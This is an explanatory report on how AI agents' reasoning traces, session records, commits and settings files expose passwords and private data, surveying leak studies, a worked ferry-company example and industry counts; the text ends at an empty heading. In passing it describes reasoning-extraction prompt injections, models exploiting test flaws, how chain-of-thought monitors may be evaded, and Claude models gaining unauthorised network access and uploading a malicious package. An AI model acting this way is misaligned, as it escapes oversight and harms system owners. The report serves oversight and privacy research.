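# AI agent transparency and the confidentiality of the secrets agents handle

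## Why do agents show their work, and how do secrets get into it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, browse the web, or read and send email, and it chooses each step itself. Developers train and instruct agents to explain what they are doing because people otherwise have little basis for judging whether an agent did the right thing. The same agents handle passwords, access keys, customer files and private correspondence because many useful tasks require them. The explanations and the secrets appear in the same stream of text, so secrets end up in the records people keep for oversight.

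### What a run leaves behind

The model inside an agent only reads and writes text. To open a file, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request. The host, an ordinary program around the model, carries out the request and adds the result, the *tool output*, to the text the model reads next. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of coding agents, defines the *context window* as the block of text the model reads at one time. The user's request goes into it, along with project files, notes from earlier sessions and instruction files (often named AGENTS.md), in which a team describes how it wants agents to behave. Error messages and failed tests go in too, so that the model can try again. The window doesn't separate sensitive text from the rest, so the model can repeat a password in whatever it writes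 afterwards, just as it can repeat a line of code.

An agent's run produces several kinds of record. The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works through a problem, before it answers or makes its next tool call. The *session record* is the stored history of the whole run: prompts, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and replies. It accumulates automatically, whether or not anyone reads it. The agent also writes some records for a reader. A *progress note* describes how far the work has got, for a colleague or the agent's next session. A *commit* is a saved change to a project's code with a message attached. A *pull request* is a request for colleagues to merge one or more commits into the shared version, with a description of what changed and why.

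These records matter more when a person follows the work less closely. Jha and colleagues sort coding agents into six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, up to agents that start maintenance tasks on their own. They single out two steps between levels as changes in security. At level 3, the agent begins to execute commands instead of only proposing them. At level 4, the developer stops approving individual steps and reviews only the finished result, typically a pull request, so the developer must rely on the records to see what the agent did along the way.

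### Credentials and private data

The secrets in these records are of two kinds, which do different damage when they leak. A *credential* is a string that grants access to a system, such as a password, an API key (the password one program uses to call another) or a token. Anyone who has the string can use it, because the system checks only the string, not who sent it. A leaked credential is therefore an immediate danger to everyone who relies on the system, but the owner can make every leaked copy useless simply by cancelling the old string and issuing a new one. The damage depends on whether anyone notices the leak and how soon the credential is replaced.

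*Private data* is information about people or organisations that not everyone who can read a given record should see, such as a diagnosis, a salary or the terms of an unsigned contract. The harm depends on who reads it. A nurse reads a patient's test result as part of the job, but the patient could suffer lasting harm if their employer read it. A leaked diagnosis also can't be cancelled and replaced the way a password can.

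Private information in a record is not necessarily a leak. The usual standard is *contextual privacy*, which allows information to flow only where the setting it came from makes that appropriate. The idea goes back to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called it contextual integrity. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what sort of information it is and on what terms the sender first got it. For example, an agent with access to someone's mailbox might need to move a meeting because she has a hospital appointment. It can tell a colleague "She is unavailable on Tuesday morning", but "She is at the oncology clinic on Tuesday morning" would be a leak, even though it is true and the agent had permission to read the source. A program that looks for suspicious strings can often recognise an API key by its shape, but it is much less likely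 to flag the sentence about the clinic.

### Where the habits come from

A *transparency habit* is a trained or instructed tendency to write down reasoning, log steps or publish progress. Agents have several such habits with separate origins, and fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

The deepest reason is training. Developers reward reasoning models for reaching a right answer after a long stretch of written reasoning, or trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training mostly leaves the trace alone, because the reward depends on the final answer and the trace changes only in ways that help the model reach it. Developers do reward and penalise replies to users for how they look, so a model may well learn not to recite a password in a reply. This does not directly teach it to keep the password out of the trace. Korbak and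 colleagues make this argument about intent to misbehave, which a trace may show even when the reply hides it, but it seems to apply to passwords too. Some developers leave the trace alone on purpose. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI restated a commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models.

Instructions add to this. A developer who has watched an agent delete the wrong folder will soon add "explain each command before you run it" to the instruction file. The agent then explains its commands in every session, including sessions where those commands contain credentials.

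Agents on long tasks tend to keep written notes, because a context window is finite and the model retains nothing when a session ends. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, summarises what Anthropic's engineers saw when they ran agents over many sessions without such notes: unfinished features, duplicated work, and projects that the agent declared complete too early. The engineers then had a first agent set up a list of features, a version history and a progress file, and had a coding agent work through the list session by session. According to Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a software vendor's notes on the method, it comes from a post that Justin Young of Anthropic published in November 2025, and the progress file is called claude-progress.txt. Zapvol recommends such files over the model's own context because the information in them is "lossless and always available".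 The same is true of any password that an agent accidentally copies into them.

The pattern has spread widely, partly because it is easy to set up. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, estimates that an engineer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a single data file, and a speaker at the 2026 AI Engineer Europe conference taught the same arrangement of persistent files. The pattern may not last in its present form. Anthropic's engineers recall in *Scaling Managed Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, so they added resets to the host program. They warn that such workarounds depend on assumptions about a model's weaknesses that become outdated as models improve. Resets make written notes more necessary, so an agent that can do without resets might also write fewer notes.

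Reviewers also ask agents for evidence. A reviewer who gets a pull request from an agent has good reason to distrust the sentence "I tested this and it works", so they ask for the test output and the agent pastes it in. Teams ask the same of human colleagues, but people usually notice when the output contains a customer's address. Formal safety arrangements also include this kind of review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull-request reviews among the measures that can block an agent's action, alongside automated monitoring of session records after the fact.

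### The safety case for reasoning that people can read

A large part of the field thinks that having agents show their work is more than a convenience and shouldn't be trimmed wherever it causes trouble. Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from competing laboratories, universities and government, wrote the standard case for protecting readable reasoning.

The argument starts from how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, computes. For each word or word-piece it produces, the model passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't travel back down within a pass, so the model can use a late result in a new round of computing only by writing it down as text and reading it again. Any sufficiently long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before therefore has to go through the reasoning trace, which serves as the model's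 working memory. Models also learn language from human writing and by default use words in their ordinary meanings, so on hard enough tasks some of the reasoning has to appear in a form people can follow.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They rely on it most because the most serious things an agent might do, such as sabotaging a project or secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, would probably take long planning. Models also have a propensity to think out loud when they don't need to, which is useful but much less dependable, since a model could stop doing it. In practice, traces have been revealing. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Others fell for a *prompt injection* (text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then obeys as an instruction) and wrote that they were transferring money because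 a website had told them to. A *monitor*, an automated overseer that reads traces for signs of misconduct, can catch the second case before the money is sent.

The paper lists several gaps in this kind of monitoring. The trace may contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part happens inside the network. Some dangerous acts take hardly any reasoning. A model that knows about the monitor may learn to write reasoning that evades it, and new designs that reason in numbers instead of words would leave nothing to read. Still, *Monitoring Monitorability* compared the methods directly and found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the agent's actions. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor than short ones, but they also have more room for a stray password.

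*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a behaviour of interest from an agent's reasoning and actions, and the evidence on it from late 2026 is mixed at best. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers tracked two indirect measures of it: how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning may contain. They expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. However, the experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) suggest that developers can preserve monitorability by training for it, though it is not yet clear how long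 the gains survive further training. If agents' reasoning is becoming less readable, developers have a fairly urgent reason not to sacrifice that readability carelessly for other goals, including confidentiality.

Korbak and colleagues' argument implies that transparency and confidentiality conflict less in the reasoning trace than one might expect. A model that has read a password can look back at it in the tool output whenever it needs it, so copying it into the reasoning is a tendency rather than a necessity. A trace with "the password from the settings file" in place of the password still shows the plan. The risk lies in how the model is trained to write this way. Korbak and colleagues warn against rewarding or penalising the content of the trace, even for modest ends such as brevity or inoffensive language, because a model under that pressure may produce a trace that reflects its decisions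 less faithfully. Experiments are needed to determine whether training for privacy does this kind of damage.

The paper raises a related worry about showing traces to users. Users could report problems they see, but visible traces also expose the developer to legal and reputational trouble, and the developer's natural response is to train the model until its traces look safe. The paper doesn't recommend for or against showing them. A trace that recites a customer's password is a clear example of such trouble. Leaks therefore threaten readable reasoning, because each one gives the developer a respectable reason to clean up the text that monitors depend on.

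### What overseers do with the records

Laboratories already use these records to monitor their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers, in order: probes on the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. People then respond, and OpenAI wants them to step in before an incident grows. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents, which is another reason to keep old session records.

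A security failure at Anthropic shows the value of keeping a full archive. In the summer of 2026, the company found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a first scan of about 141,000 session records found three incidents but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while assembling records to share with METR, an outside evaluator, and found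 a fourth incident in them that was by then seven months old.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million records (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The company found the fourth incident because it still had its records from January and could go back to them. The first pass searched for literal strings. A cautious privacy filter would probably remove IP addresses from stored text, which would have made that pass much less effective. But the archive also holds hundreds of millions of detailed accounts of what agents read and did, so guarding it is a considerable responsibility.

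### One password, followed through

An invented case shows how a secret can get from a file into all of these records without an attacker or any mistake noticeable at the time.

A ferry company's booking website has been unable to connect to its database since someone changed the database password this morning. A developer asks an agent to find the cause, fix it and open a pull request with an explanation. The agent reads the error log, which shows a rejected login. It then opens the settings file, which is stored on the developer's machine and deliberately kept out of the shared code. Among other things, the file contains the new password, `tide#Lantern7`. The tool that reads files returns whole files, so the password is now in the tool output and therefore in the agent's context window.

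While working on the problem, the model writes something like this in its reasoning trace: the password in the settings file is `tide#Lantern7`, but the site may be treating everything after the # sign as a comment and sending only `tide`. The diagnosis is correct, and a reader can check it quickly. To confirm it, the agent runs the database's command-line program with the full password typed into the command. The login succeeds, and the password is now in a tool call as well as the reasoning trace.

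At each step, the host sends a request to the company that provides the model. In the simplest arrangement, the model retains nothing between steps, so the host resends the whole context each time. If the agent opened the settings file at step 4 of a 30-step session, the next 26 requests carry the password to the provider. What the provider keeps depends on its terms. Mistral AI, for instance, reserves the right to process traffic for abuse monitoring unless the customer has activated zero data retention, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party digest of such terms. The host also saves the session record on the developer's own machine so that the developer can resume or inspect the run.

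The agent then writes in its progress note that the settings reader cut short a password with a # in it, `tide#Lantern7`. It adds that the reader now works, but that the timetable service uses the same reader and still needs a check. This is an excellent note for whoever picks up the timetable service tomorrow. Finally, the agent opens a pull request that corrects the code that reads settings and adds a test to make sure the fault does not come back. The test needs a sample password with a #, and the agent uses the one that caused the fault. The pull request description shows the value before and after the fix, as proof.

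| Where the password now is | Who can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output and context window | The developer watching the session; any other tool or agent to which the host passes the text | Until the session ends or the host trims the text |
| Reasoning trace | The provider and its monitors; the developer, if the product shows reasoning in full | As long as any log or session record that contains it |
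| Provider's request log | The provider's automated checks, and staff with authority to investigate | For the period in the provider's terms |
| Local session record | Anyone who can use the developer's account, other programs that run under it, and whoever holds the backups | Until someone deletes it, which few people think to do |
| Progress note | Everyone with access to the project folder, and every later agent session that starts by reading it | Until someone edits it; longer if the team commits it |
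| Commit and pull request | Everyone with access to the code, automated reviewers, people who get the notification emails; the whole world if the project is public | In the version history, even after a later commit removes the line |

With each row, more people can read the password, though no single step looks reckless. It starts in a file that one developer can open, and by evening it is in the inbox of everyone who follows the project. The repair required very little of this exposure. Only the test login needed the real password, and something other than the model could have supplied it. An invented value such as `abc#123` would have worked just as well in the permanent test.

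If the agent had checked its repair by fetching a few bookings, it would have exposed passengers' names and dates of birth in the same way. The company can replace the password that afternoon, but not a passenger's date of birth. Anyone who found the password before the change and could reach the database may also have copied the whole passenger list.

### Useful to whom?

An *overseer* is a person or system entitled to check what an agent did and why. A record is most useful to an overseer when it is complete, specific, written in plain language, and still available months later. The same qualities make it useful to anyone else who obtains it, such as a thief or a curious colleague, so improving the record for the overseer tends to make it more valuable to others too.

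The overlap is large but not total. Whoever oversees the ferry company's agent needs to know that it opened the settings file and logged in with the password it found there, which server it logged in to, and whether the password then went anywhere it should not have. For nearly all of this, a label could stand in for the password itself. Sometimes, though, an overseer or investigator needs the actual characters. The fault in the booking site was a single # sign, which a record with the password blacked out would have hidden from the reviewer. An investigator who finds a password on a criminal forum needs something to compare it with to learn which session it came from. Anthropic needed the addresses for its search. The overseer's best argument for keeping everything is that nobody can tell beforehand which details will matter in a later inquiry, but the people whose passwords and dates of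 birth are in the archive have an equally good argument for keeping less.

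## How often do reasoning traces repeat private data?

The ferry company's agent copied the database password into its reasoning trace, though it could have looked it up again in the tool output. Researchers have measured how often real models do this, mostly using the personal details of invented people. The rates depend heavily on the model and on what counts as a leak. In the study that later work builds on, reasoning models wrote at least one private value into about half of their traces, despite instructions to leave out private data they didn't need. Other experiments have found a different kind of leak, in which the model infers private information that no single document revealed.

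### Two tests with invented users

In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues had 17 language models act as personal assistants. The models ranged in size from 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some answered directly, some were prompted to think step by step, and others were reasoning models, trained to write a trace before answering. Nearly all were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because many companies with closed models don't release the raw trace.

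The main test used 20 invented people, each with a profile of 26 fields such as name, age, medication, religion and favourite food. Each prompt gave the model one profile and an errand, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and asked it to share one field. There were eight errands, and every combination of person, field and errand made 4,160 prompts. An answer key listed which fields were appropriate to share for each errand. For example, a doctor's office may need the patient's age, but a restaurant doesn't. Green and colleagues scored each model on *utility*, the share of appropriate requests it fulfilled, and on *privacy*, the share of prompts in which it revealed nothing inappropriate.

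Under the instructions, which Green and colleagues print in full, keeping unnecessary user data out of both the reasoning and the answer was "of paramount importance". The instructions included placeholders such as `<age>` for referring to personal details.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the personal details it found in a trace or an answer, and a program checked the list against the profile. The count excluded placeholders. As a check, the researchers ran the larger GPT-4o on 100 of the traces. In 93 of them, GPT-4o mini had found at least as much personal data as GPT-4o.

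A second test was closer to an agent's work. The models operated simulated websites (a shop, Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab) for up to ten actions per task. Their background material included more information than the task needed. A task counted as a leak if any of its actions leaked. In this test GPT-4o mini judged meaning as well as wording, so "antihistamine" counted as a leak if the material mentioned medication for itching.

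### Traces leaked more than answers

These are the main-test results for eight reasoning models. The four whose names begin with "R1-" are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

| Model | Traces that contain a value from the profile | Answers that reveal something inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 28% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 53% | 11% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 54% | 12% |
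| R1-Qwen-32B | 51% | 9% |
| s1-32B | 19% | 15% |
| s1.1-32B | 78% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 5% |

The average is 51% for traces and about 15% for answers. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the trace column seems to count any value from the profile, including values the model was allowed to give in its answer. Still, DeepSeek-R1, which leaked private data in its answers least often of the eight models, wrote private values into half of its traces.

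Most of the models used a placeholder in fewer than 1% of traces, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at about 5%. These low rates alone arguably don't show that the models disobeyed the prompt, because it offered placeholders without requiring them, and a model could comply by writing "the user's age" without the number.

Researchers call a model's ability to follow instructions about its trace *controllability*. The share of traces with actual values is the better measure of this ability, and these models did badly on it.

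Reasoning didn't reliably make the answers safer either. R1-Llama-8B leaked less in its answers than the non-reasoning model it was built from (28% against 36%), but s1.1 leaked far more than the model it was built from (32% against 5%). On the simulated websites, the reasoning models leaked in 5% to 17% of tasks, but they completed only 13% to 42% of the tasks. An agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to leak, so a more competent agent might well leak more.

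### Longer reasoning, more private data

Green and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would help by fixing the length of the trace in three of the reasoning models. When a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning before the trace reached the set length, they replaced the marker with words such as "But, wait", and they ended the reasoning once it reached that length.

As the limit rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or word-pieces), the share of traces with private data rose by about 12 percentage points. The privacy score of the answers improved by about 10 points over the same range. Part of that improvement made the models less helpful, because two of the three also refused more requests that they should have fulfilled. Green and colleagues think the models went over the data again, reconsidered, and shared less of everything.

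That reading is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the inserted words, because "But, wait" suggests to a model that its last conclusion was wrong. The websites provide better evidence on length, since nobody inserted anything there. Reasoning models on those sites wrote traces up to six times as long as those of models that were only prompted to think step by step, and the longer traces held more private data. Monitors also tend to do better with longer traces, so a developer who shortens them for privacy may lose some oversight.

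### Mostly plain copying

To find out why the models leaked, the researchers read 100 leaking traces and 100 leaking answers and labelled the cause of each leak. For the traces, 74.8% of the labels were "recollection", meaning the model restated one private value, as in "The user's age is 34." Another 16.5% marked traces that restated several values, and 6.8% marked traces that called the user by name. These percentages cover only traces that had already leaked, so they are not leak rates.

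The test makes this kind of leak more likely because every prompt asks for one named field, and the most natural first step is to look up that field and write it down. An agent that spends an hour repairing a website has more varied reasons to mention what it has read, so the split is probably different there.

Leaks in answers had more varied causes, most of them errors of judgement. In the largest group (39.8% of labels), the model misread the situation, for example by assuming that a job interviewer needs to know how many hours a week someone exercises. In 15.6%, it argued that the detail was less sensitive than another, and in 10.9% it assumed that whoever asked must have a good reason. In a few answers, the model both refused and leaked. In one of these, it declined to answer and then noted that the user's chronic back pain was not relevant to the restaurant.

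A model that knows it should not share someone's age may still write the age in its trace while deciding how to answer. Better judgement about what to share would prevent many of the leaks in answers, but it wouldn't by itself stop the model from copying private data into its trace.

### Replacing the values in the trace

If copying is only a tendency, removing the private values from the trace should not harm the work. Green and colleagues tried this with a procedure they call RANA ("reason, anonymise, answer"). After the model finished reasoning, they had GPT-4o mini find every private value in the trace, replaced each with a placeholder, and then let the model write its answer.

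On average, privacy in the answers improved by about 3 percentage points, but utility fell by about 8. Results varied widely by model. R1-Llama-70B lost 15 points of utility and QwQ lost 2, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 5.

A further experiment helps explain the differences. The researchers changed the form of a detail in the trace but not in the prompt, for example from "Female" to "Woman", and checked which form appeared in the answer. Most models used the prompt's form more often, and QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 did so most consistently. Placeholders in the trace made little difference for those two because they took the value from the profile anyway.

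The other models could have done the same, since they still had the profile. Green and colleagues suspect that a trace full of placeholders made them more cautious, so they refused requests they would otherwise have met. If so, the lost utility shows that editing a trace in the middle of a task can change what the model does next, not that a model needs the literal value to reason. Editing a stored copy after the task has ended carries no such risk, and a model trained to write placeholders itself might behave differently.

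### Private conclusions from harmless pieces

An agent can also leak private information that it infers rather than copies. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares a user's weekly expense report for the user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a matching lunch. The address book identifies the lunch companion as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. Each record reveals little on its own, but the agent combines them, infers that the user may be looking for a job with the competitor, and includes this in the report.

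A filter that searches for the user's stored details would not catch this leak, because the conclusion is not in any of the records. Nobody could add the conclusion to a list of forbidden strings without first drawing the same inference. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), for example, counts protected words from the prompt that reappear in the trace or the answer, so its count misses such conclusions. A person or another model has to read for meaning to detect them.

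Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks on this pattern. Each task offers the agent six tools, of which it needs two to five. Each needed tool returns information required for the task, along with one fragment of a private conclusion that isn't required. Automated judges confirmed for each task that the fragments together supported the conclusion but no single result did. The agent chose its tools, then wrote its response from stored results so that no live service could interfere.

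Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran all the tasks with reasoning switched on, which gave 4,000 pairs of trace and answer. The private conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the traces and 81.4% of the answers. It appeared in both for 2,855 pairs, only in the trace for 440 (11%), only in the answer for 402, and in neither for 303. The answers leaked the conclusion almost as often as the traces, quite unlike the pattern in *Leaky Thoughts*. A model can write "the user's age is 34" in its trace and still decline to share the age, but in these tasks the inference looked like part of a thorough answer, and the models mostly included it.

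The same four models leaked slightly less often with reasoning on (81.4% of answers) than with it off (89.4%). With reasoning on, instructing them to include only what the task required lowered the rate to 69.8%, and task completion fell by about four points.

Qiao and colleagues warn that these rates do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. They placed a private fragment beside every necessary fact, so even a careful agent had to handle all the pieces. Few people would mind revealing some of the "sensitive" conclusions, such as one worked example's secret that a person has packet addressing signals in a network trace. But other tasks concern criminal records, and in one of them the leak was avoidable. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 both had to check whether two records matched, using the same evidence. GPT-5.4 reported that they matched, while Qwen3-32B added that the record concerned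 custody and a court outcome.

### Results from late 2026

Most of the reasoning models in *Leaky Thoughts* date from early 2025 or before, which is old for this field. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) provides a newer measurement. The models acted as assistants for organisations such as a hospital, a tax office and a health insurer. Each model's prompt contained the invented records of three people and a rule to give personal data only to the person it concerned. A logged-in user then asked for somebody else's data, either directly or through a trick, such as offering a wrong social security number and asking for a correction.

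| Model | Private record only in the trace | Private record in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 0% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 7% | 79% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 13% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 0% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 20% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 23% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 49% | 0% |

A low figure in the first column can be a bad sign. Apertus 8B seldom leaked data only in its trace because it usually leaked it in its answer too. Olmo 3.1 32B almost never leaked data in its answers, but half of its replies exposed a record when the trace is included. Gemma 4 31B had low leakage in both, so a model can produce readable reasoning without leaking heavily.

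When Otroshi Shahreza told models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning, trace-only leaks did not drop significantly for any model tested this way. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 13% to 17%. These tests used a different prompt and newer models, but the result agrees with the earlier finding about placeholders. Training may reduce these leaks even though instructions did not.

The requests in this test were attempts to obtain private data, and the rates were much lower when the question was unrelated to anyone's records. When asked about a form's deadline, most models repeated other people's data in 0% to 7% of replies, but Olmo 3 7B did so in 32%.

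None of these studies measured the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Copying private data into reasoning traces has persisted from one generation of open models to the next, and ordinary instructions still do little to prevent it, so it would be unwise to assume that the leading models don't do it. Rates of trace-only leaks ranged from 3% to 49% in the same test, so a company has to measure the model it uses to know how large the problem is.

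### If nobody sees the trace

Providers often hide the raw trace from users. When a hidden trace repeats a diagnosis, that diagnosis was already in the prompt or the tool output, where anyone who can open the full session record can read it. The repetition does extra harm only if the trace reaches someone who could not see the input, or if it affects what such a person sees.

This can happen by accident when a model finishes its reasoning, begins its answer, and then starts reasoning again in the part that the user reads. In one example from Green and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 correctly used the placeholder for age and refused to answer, but then resumed reasoning in the answer and wrote that the user was 41. Across the eight models, an average of 5.55% of answers contained spilled reasoning, with or without private data. The rate was 26.4% for s1 and averaged about 2.6% for the other seven.

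An attacker can also try to get the trace with a prompt injection that tells the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Green and colleagues compared a simple attack of this kind with one that asked the model to repeat its prompt. In 24.7% of cases on average, the reasoning attack revealed at least one private detail that the prompt attack did not, with rates from about 10% to 50% depending on the model. The attack had much less effect on two closed models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, lowering the privacy scores of their answers by less than 3 points.

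Many providers of closed models hide the reasoning trace but show users a summary of it, which can also leak private data. Green and colleagues found private data in 41% of o4-mini's summaries and 34% of Claude Sonnet 4's, compared with 24% and 10% of the models' answers. The 41% figure is rough, since only about 8% of o4-mini's replies came with a summary. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) told models to reveal a piece of information only to users who gave the right password, and never to reveal the password itself. When users made plain requests without the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers leaked nothing, but the summaries of its reasoning often contained the password. In one case, a summary explaining why the user could not have a campfire story included the password for it.

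Some systems also feed earlier reasoning back to the model on the next turn. Otroshi Shahreza removed the other people's records from the prompt after the first reply, then asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of a record from its old reasoning in 8 of 57 conversations, and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. The remaining models almost never did.

Hiding the trace doesn't prevent a leak when the reasoning shapes the answer. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether a named person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. It answered "no" for most of the people without one. The model had looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal was a strong hint that the person had one.

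How well a trace stays hidden depends on the product as well as the model. A chatbot provider can withhold the trace and keep its logs private. A coding agent stores its session record on the developer's machine, and developers sometimes share these records with credentials still in them.

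## How do coding agents leak credentials through code, settings and saved sessions?

Most of the evidence on leaks from coding agents concerns real credentials rather than those of invented users. Developers publish vast amounts of code, along with the settings and logs that agents leave beside it, and security companies can search it all. In 2026 these companies reported thousands of credentials in files that exist only because of coding agents. Most of those leaks have little to do with agents explaining their work. Developers were typing keys into code and publishing it long before agents existed, and now they have more places to do so. Saved sessions are an exception, and in October 2026 an attacker broke into systems at the company that makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, partly by using a few credentials from saved sessions.

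### Keys in published code

A developer who writes an API key directly into a program publishes the key along with the program. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection tools, found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. That was 34% more than the year before and the largest annual rise it has recorded. The number of commits grew faster, by 43% to about 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6% in the year when, according to GitGuardian, coding with AI became a habit.

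Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The rate is probably the number of secrets per hundred commits rather than the share of commits that contain one, because dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%. A commit containing ten keys would therefore count ten times.

GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for the gap, because developers decide what to accept, edit and publish, and they can override an assistant's warnings. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, an article on the same figures, also questions whether one assistant is unusually careless. It attributes the gap to speed, with developers connecting services and committing a working prototype before anyone has asked where the keys should be kept.

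The rate could be twice as high even if Claude Code leaked nothing that its users would not have leaked themselves. An agent can write a lot of code between commits, and a large commit is more likely to contain a key. People who use coding agents may be less experienced or build more prototypes. They may also connect their programs to more AI services, each of which needs its own key. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% in a year. However, the 1.5% covers all public commits, including those by Claude Code and other agents, so the gap between agents and unaided people might be larger than it looks. Measuring the agent's own effect would require following the same developers on similar projects before and after they started using it, and adjusting for commit size. GitGuardian also gains customers when leaks look common, which doesn't justify dismissing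 its counts but does make an independent comparison desirable.

Secrets also appear in places that outsiders can't search. GitGuardian reports that a company's internal repositories (project files with their version history) are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets in the code. About 28% of the incidents it sees start outside repositories, in places such as Slack or Jira, where people paste a password because a colleague needs it urgently.

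Companies are also slow to replace leaked credentials. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested a set of credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked. An agent's record from last year can therefore still expose working credentials.

### Keys in the files that agents start from

Developers also put credentials in files that agents need before they can do any work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. Developers list the tools in a configuration file, and many of the tools require a key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, were valid credentials. According to Help Net Security, Google API keys made up nearly a fifth of the total, and 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which often include the database password.

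The other 91% are not necessarily harmless. Some may have worked for months before their owners cancelled them, and some kinds of secret cannot be checked automatically. GitGuardian estimates that a security team that prioritized only confirmed credentials would miss 46% of the critical ones.

Popular setup guides with instructions to paste the key directly into the configuration file or the command that starts the tool are a major cause of the MCP leaks. A developer who follows such a guide and then publishes the project leaks the key, even if the agent has never run.

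Radware's *The New .env* describes the same mistake in instruction files such as AGENTS.md. The title refers to the `.env` file, where programmers traditionally keep a project's secrets and which they know not to publish. An instruction file is riskier in one respect, because the agent reads it at the start of each session. Any key in the file therefore enters the context window, even if the task doesn't need it.

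### What "don't ask again" saves

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. The developer can agree once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule that lets Claude Code run matching commands without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule is saved in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file inside the project folder.

The rule is sometimes a pattern, such as any command that starts with `npm test`. At other times it is the exact command, character for character. For the ferry company's test login, the saved rule could look like this:

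`Bash(mysql -h db.ferry.example -p'tide#Lantern7' bookings)`

The password is now in a settings file in plain text. If the company changes the password, the rule will no longer match the command that the agent needs, but the old line will stay in the file until someone removes it. The developer saw a permission request and had little reason to think that approving it would store the password.

The fault is in the program around the model. *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Apiiro, a software security company, reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Apiiro also compared 16 coding agents, and Claude Code was the only one that wrote the full command into a project file by default, according to a German article on the findings, *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026).

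Cornelißen advises developers to approve patterns instead of single commands. This keeps passwords out of the file but weakens oversight. A rule that covers every `mysql` command would let the agent delete the bookings table without asking. A rule for the exact command permits only one login, but it puts the password in the file. Cornelißen also suggests referring to the password by a variable name, such as `$DB_URL`, and letting the computer fill in the value when the command runs. The developer can then approve the exact command, and the file holds only the variable name.

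### Apiiro's counts

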